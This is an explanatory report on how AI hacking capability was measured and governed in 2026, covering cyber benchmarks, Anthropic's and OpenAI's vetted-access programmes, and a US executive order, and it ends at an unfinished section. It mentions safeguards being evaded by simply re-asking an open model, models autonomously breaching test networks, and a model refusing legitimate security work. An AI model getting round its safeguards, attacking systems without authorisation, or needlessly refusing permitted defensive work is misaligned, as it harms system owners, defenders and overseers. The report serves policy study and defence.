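# Governing AI hacking capability when it spreads beyond a few frontier developers

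## What AI hacking capability is and how it is measured

AI hacking capability is an AI model's ability to find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The models are mostly general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acting as agents. They run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to try next. Their hacking ability comes largely from their skill at programming.

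On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected defenders but did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it on a range of tests. Anthropic held its model back voluntarily, and it expected the capability to spread before long, potentially to developers less committed to deploying it safely. Can voluntary arrangements between developers manage the risk once others have the capability?

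### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Vulnerabilities are usually fixed with a patch, which the software's maintainers issue and each operator then has to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. An N-day is a vulnerability for which a patch has been released. It is still dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and attack machines whose operators have not yet updated.

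Three examples that Anthropic described show the range of these flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, where automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities together to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

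Learning of a flaw first is equally useful to a maintainer, who can write a patch, and an attacker, who can write an exploit. Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. Defenders can also use AI models to test their own systems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks having frontier models look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

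Attackers and defenders may still not gain equally from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

### Closed and open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own computers and modify it.

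Safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, depend heavily on this difference. The developer of a closed model handles every request, so it can run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse), monitor how people use the model, ban accounts, repair a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model. These protections are imperfect. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI tested more than 30 leading systems over two years and found weaknesses in every set of safeguards it tested.

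Open-weight developers have far fewer ways to prevent misuse. They cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's computer or ban its users. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that testers did not need to undo it in the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times. Open release has benefits, including private hosting and safety research that needs access to the weights, but nobody can recall a model once it is released. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months.

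### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests are narrow tasks, many of them "capture-the-flag" challenges in which the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. They cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice with roughly one to three years of security experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

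AISI also uses the same kind of task to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The method has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. It also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do with more tokens. A larger weakness is that each narrow task tests one skill, while an intruder has to string dozens of actions together.

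A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In AISI's "The Last Ones", the model must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a corporate network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include surveying the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and analysing unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model gets a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 a run for one of Anthropic's models from the previous winter.

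The range is an easier target than a well-run company. It has no security staff or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. The exercise also begins after the intruder has gained access. A low score is hard to interpret too, because a model that stalls may lack the particular hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is designed to be hard to exploit, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Earlier benchmarks mostly counted a crash as success. *ExploitBench* divides the work into 16 capabilities across five levels. The model first has to reach the faulty code, then make it misbehave.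 Next, it builds a controlled way of reading or altering memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage. It then extends its control past the barrier. At the top level, it runs code of its own choosing, which is what an attacker wants.

A program grades each submission without an AI judge. It plants fresh random values in memory and requires the exploit to work in three separate rounds, so an exploit that relies on a memorised or guessed address fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

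For each flaw, ExploitBench gives a model the patch and three attempts of 300 turns. It therefore tests whether the model can exploit known flaws (N-days), but not whether it can discover flaws. It also doesn't cover what comes after a successful exploit, such as evading security software, staying inside the system, or coping with an unknown version of the browser. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a success rate for real attacks.

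### What the April 2026 models could do

At the start of 2024, the leading models completed barely a tenth of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, they completed about half. The first model to complete any expert-level task appeared in April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

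The range result drew more attention. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones" from start to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result does not show how well it could attack the industrial part. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

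A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten, and "Cooling Tower" in three. That improvement came without a new model release, so test results for one version of a model can go out of date within weeks.

The two models' results differed much more on ExploitBench. The figures below, from Lee and Brumley, show on how many of the 41 flaws each of four closed models reached each rung.

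| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained a hold inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reached the top on one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The other models generally did not fail because they ran out of turns, which Lee and Brumley take as a sign that those models lacked the necessary reasoning. Mythos Preview was expensive, though, averaging about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

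### The dispute over the size of the jump

Anthropic called Mythos Preview "a leap" in cyber skills, but Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a subcommittee of the US Congress in June that there had been no sudden jump. The Forum is an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites researchers' forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. Leading models then scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. The paper also reports that AI systems had been finding real vulnerabilities for nearly two years. One found a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, and in 2025 a Berkeley team's agents found 15 zero-days and Google's Big Sleep found about 20 vulnerabilities.

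A week after that testimony, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review separates finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits, and most of the disagreement depends on that distinction. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, which Epoch attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score.

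The evidence on discovery is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had funded the search with up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, received reports of one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

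Meserole's evidence is fairly strong for programming and discovery, but it barely covers exploit development, where Epoch and ExploitBench both find a break from the trend. AISI's time horizons also fit poorly with the "on trend" claim. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. It then found both April models well above even the faster trend. It could not tell how far above, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI left open whether this was a one-off or a new, faster trend.

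Other sceptics accept the results but doubt that they matter much. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the model merely lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, and that the major signals-intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) similarly said that the model finds more flaws than its predecessors and can do so with weaker prompts. Both may well be right, but the lower cost is a large part of the problem for anyone trying to govern the capability, because it lets many groups do what only a few well-funded states could do before.

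Later models have gone well past the April level. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved a harder range in every completed run. The range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at five hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 of computing. It also notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model some help. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

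Real attacks have so far looked much cruder than those in tests. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that by late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency attributed their lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

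## How developers give selected defenders early access

Early access lets selected defenders or governments use a model before its general release, or in place of a general release. The organisations a developer selects are called trusted partners. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers can freely use a comparable model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both work this way. In spring 2026 the two companies had quite different views on how many people to let in, but by December their programmes looked much alike.

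### From a test result to a restricted release

Developers publish safety frameworks, policies that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reached the "high" level for cyber capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still released the model broadly because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It restricted only GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it trained to refuse less and to do extra security work, such as analysing a program without its source code.

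A framework threshold is a looser constraint than it may sound, because the developer sets it, judges whether a model has reached it and decides what follows. OpenAI also argues that developers cannot wait for a model to reach a threshold before adding safeguards, since people can already make an existing model much better at hacking by giving it better tools and more computing time.

Anthropic withheld the whole Mythos Preview model from wide release. It wanted to release models of this class widely eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company still lacked such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer.

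These safeguards are hard to build because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. Blocking the request hinders defenders, but allowing it may help an intruder. Both companies therefore check who is asking as well as what they ask for.

### Project Glasswing

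Anthropic launched Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview with eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security suppliers CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, secure individual devices and run penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system). Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. After free credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

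In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic selected organisations mainly by how much damage an attack could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

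The company did not think 200 partners would be enough. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. A programme that picks its members one at a time could not grow to that size before other developers caught up.

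The first wide release came a week after the June expansion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model whose safeguards passed some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Existing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Anthropic still could not reliably tell good requests from bad ones. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work. A US export directive then forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

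In August, Anthropic began offering more defenders the output of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from a user who can prompt the model directly and steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests fixes. A person has to approve each patch. Anthropic also started working with security companies that wanted to run the model inside their own products.

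Before 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. That day, Anthropic opened a broader application process. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and Glasswing members moved to the highest. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by then, but two days later Anthropic (2026) conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

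Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. In April, an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities would have had to get into the programme or steal the model. An attacker can now also look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, and AISI has found such weaknesses in earlier models.

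### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme began two months before Glasswing, on 5 February 2026, as a pilot built around GPT-5.3-Codex. At its basic level, individuals who verified their identity faced fewer obstacles in security work. A separate invitation-only programme offered more permissive models to researchers and teams. OpenAI continued to prohibit stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and any destructive or unauthorised testing. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

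Later that month, OpenAI argued for broad access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which criticises limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. OpenAI argues that this kind of capability will almost certainly become available worldwide, so the American lead is temporary. It adds that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, and that even mid-level models are useful to them, so withholding the best models from most defenders would waste the lead. OpenAI instead proposes "controlled acceleration", which means quickly equipping trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

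The forecast that the capability will spread is hard to dispute, and Anthropic made the same one. The plan also assumes that a company can vet thousands of users about as reliably as fifty, and that assumption is weaker. An intruder could steal any new account, or a dishonest applicant could obtain one. Whether wider access is worth that risk depends largely on how quickly the extra defenders use it to get patches installed.

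By May, the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ with an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a web technology. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines when the user asks to try the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and breaks into a test service to check that it works.

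GPT-5.5-Cyber was at first no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to be more permissive, and recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defensive work. A June update made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

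The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two approved levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI recommends Blue for most security teams. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which an organisation needs Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval even for organisations with Red.

### Vetting and monitoring

The table compares the access levels that defenders could apply for in December 2026, based on OpenAI's published rules and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

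| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Mythos 5.2 and others |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Mythos 5.2 and others |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.2 and others |
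| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, controlled vulnerability research | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost swapped positions on how widely to give access. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations it had chosen, but now lets independent researchers apply to use its strongest cyber model for defensive work. OpenAI argued against limiting access to a short list, but it reserves its specialised cyber models for approved organisations.

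Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly recorded vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered as a business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

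OpenAI's troubleshooting guidance for Daybreak requires individuals to have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, which makes an account much harder to steal with a password alone. A user whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose access and must verify their identity again to reapply.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest tier, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, the next tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For these tasks, Anthropic therefore relies at the Red Team tier on having chosen the right people and on monitoring what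 they do.

Participants give up some privacy so that the developers can watch for misuse. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, though some organisations are exempt. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this human review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join through it. As a backup to its filters, OpenAI compares activity with intelligence on known attackers. OpenAI says it can respond to rising risk by tightening the filters, cutting a user's quota, demanding a new login, moving the user to a lower tier or removing access. Anthropic's rules also allow it to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

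Both companies permit tests only on systems that the user owns or has permission to attack. This is difficult to confirm from a conversation with a model. Anthropic asks organisations' testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but it still relies on their word. OpenAI acknowledged in May that broader access would require greater certainty about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

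OpenAI has already found a technical error in its process for verifying individual Daybreak Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts and invited those users to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone unsuitable had obtained access. Such errors are a risk of automated vetting because one fault can affect many accounts before anyone notices.

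### Promote, manage or deny by default

Policy researchers call this approach differential access, which means shaping who can use a cyber-capable model, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out three forms. "Promote access" spreads lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible through open access and active encouragement. "Manage access" controls the distribution of medium-risk capabilities and gives certain defenders priority. "Deny by default" restricts higher-risk capabilities to select defenders rather than withholding them from everyone.

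Glasswing began as a clear case of deny by default. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as a differential access programme limited to a few major technology companies. Trusted Access was closer to managed access from the start, because anyone who could establish their identity and purpose had a way to get access, although OpenAI's most permissive models were always more restricted. The free code scans that Anthropic has offered to open-source projects since October come closest to promotion, since they bring the benefits of its strongest models to volunteers who might never apply for access.

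IAPS presents the three forms as a scale, with stricter forms for more powerful capabilities. Developers have since applied several of them to a single model. Anyone can use the model behind Fable 5.2 for ordinary programming, a vetted researcher can use it to analyse malware, and an approved team of up to 25 can use it to test the defences of a power grid. This reaches far more defenders than Glasswing did in April. But it works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who could download the model could choose their own level of access.

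### Who gets left out

All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are American. The June expansion reached more countries, but Anthropic did not name the new partners or say where they were, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

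Later that month, the export directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models while OpenAI was expanding its partnerships in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that access to Mythos was a major topic at the G7 summit. After the US government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A foreign hospital or bank could therefore meet every security requirement and still lose the tool because of a dispute in Washington. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is also unavailable in some regions.

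Anthropic's June criterion favoured organisations whose software affects 100 million people. This makes sense when access is scarce, because one fix to widely used code can protect everyone who installs it. But it does little for small organisations, such as a town's water utility that has its own mix of old equipment and nobody to run a frontier model. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients.

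TechInformed points out that this makes the intermediaries responsible for more of the oversight. They are also attractive targets. The site cites a report by the security company Guardz in which 26% of detections involved abuse of the kind of remote-management software such firms use to look after clients' computers. Anthropic's rules reduce one part of this risk. When a security firm uses Claude on a client's behalf, its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client never prompts it. But this rule would offer little protection if an attacker took over the security firm itself.

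Selecting large companies has also raised concerns about competition. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, three of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over rivals that had to wait. Axios found that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most powerful models while keeping tight control over them.

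Four Comcast employees argue against private selection in an essay for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They say no AI company knows enough about the different software that telephone networks, power stations and banks rely on to be sure of choosing the right defenders. When the criteria are unclear, an excluded organisation cannot tell whether the reason was its risk, its relevance or its connections, while a competitor with access gains a commercial advantage. Comcast has an interest in the outcome, since communications was one of the sectors largely missing from Glasswing's first group. That gap also supports the argument, because Anthropic recognised it and tried to correct it in June.

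The essay compares early access to vulnerability disclosure, where researchers and software companies once fought over every report and eventually settled on public rules. A similar framework for AI would specify who is eligible, what participants must do, the order in which access expands, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the rules. The essay does not call for licensing or heavy regulation.

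OpenAI replies that identity checks and objective criteria, increasingly automated, are fairer than case-by-case choices. OpenAI does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Under its current rules, buying its services does not guarantee access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and public organisations, might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing.

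The companies have addressed part of the criticism. Applicants to either programme can now read what each level allows, and Anthropic publishes detailed lists of the evidence it accepts and says how long decisions should take. Less has changed about who makes the decisions. The companies still write and apply the rules, apart from the US government's part in Anthropic's highest tier. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it judges the new application too.

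## Government access before release

Governments were testing unreleased frontier models well before Anthropic and OpenAI began choosing defenders for early access. American officials have tested models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a more formal process for models that are unusually good at hacking. Developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before their other trusted partners get it, though participation is officially voluntary.

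### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let it examine their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Because the testing is voluntary, each company decides whether to change or delay a model after the tests.

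The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, saw little need to go further. It took up a proposal from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then look for threats and prepare a response without any new law. The institute warned that a formal checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power".

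Britain's AISI also tests models by arrangement with developers and has no power to block a release. It publishes much of what it finds, but its access is not guaranteed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI, at least, appears to have been cooperating by then.

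### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Much of it concerns defending government networks, and it also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Section 3, which covers access to models, gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

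The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the director of CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

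There are sensible reasons to keep such a test secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and it might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot easily tell whether its next model will be covered, or plan a launch date around a review.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government then together choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

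Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", which makes the government the first partner. News reports often describe this incorrectly as a period before public release. If the framework had existed in April and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Microsoft or the Linux Foundation could start looking for flaws with it. The order sets no minimum period.

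The length of that period matters because other defenders are waiting. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, as AISI estimates, 90 days of exclusive government access could use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that time, while 30 days would use up a quarter at most.

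Joint selection could broaden access beyond the large technology firms that the companies' own programmes favoured at first. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get access to covered models where appropriate. But section 3 doesn't specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

The last clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Under its general provisions, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the clause. Section 3 also contains no pass mark, no power to delay a release and no instructions for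 what should happen if officials find something alarming.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group. This group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see the framework. But a White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

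The available details come from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Only a limited number of employees could use the model during the review, and it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

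The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption separately. The order makes no such distinction. Its threshold depends on how well a model can hack, so an open model and a closed model with the same score would both qualify. Under the reported definition, the government would ask to see only the closed one.

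The framework exempts open-weight models, but a review before release would be most useful for them, because the days before release are the developer's last chance to add protections or hold the model back. One defense of the exemption is that open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so by the time one crosses the threshold, the government should already have examined a closed model of similar ability. That would help officials know what to expect, but it would not add protections to the open model or delay its release.

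The secrecy has drawn complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* found that American allies did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to AISI.

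The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite the agreement, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Which releases the government has affected

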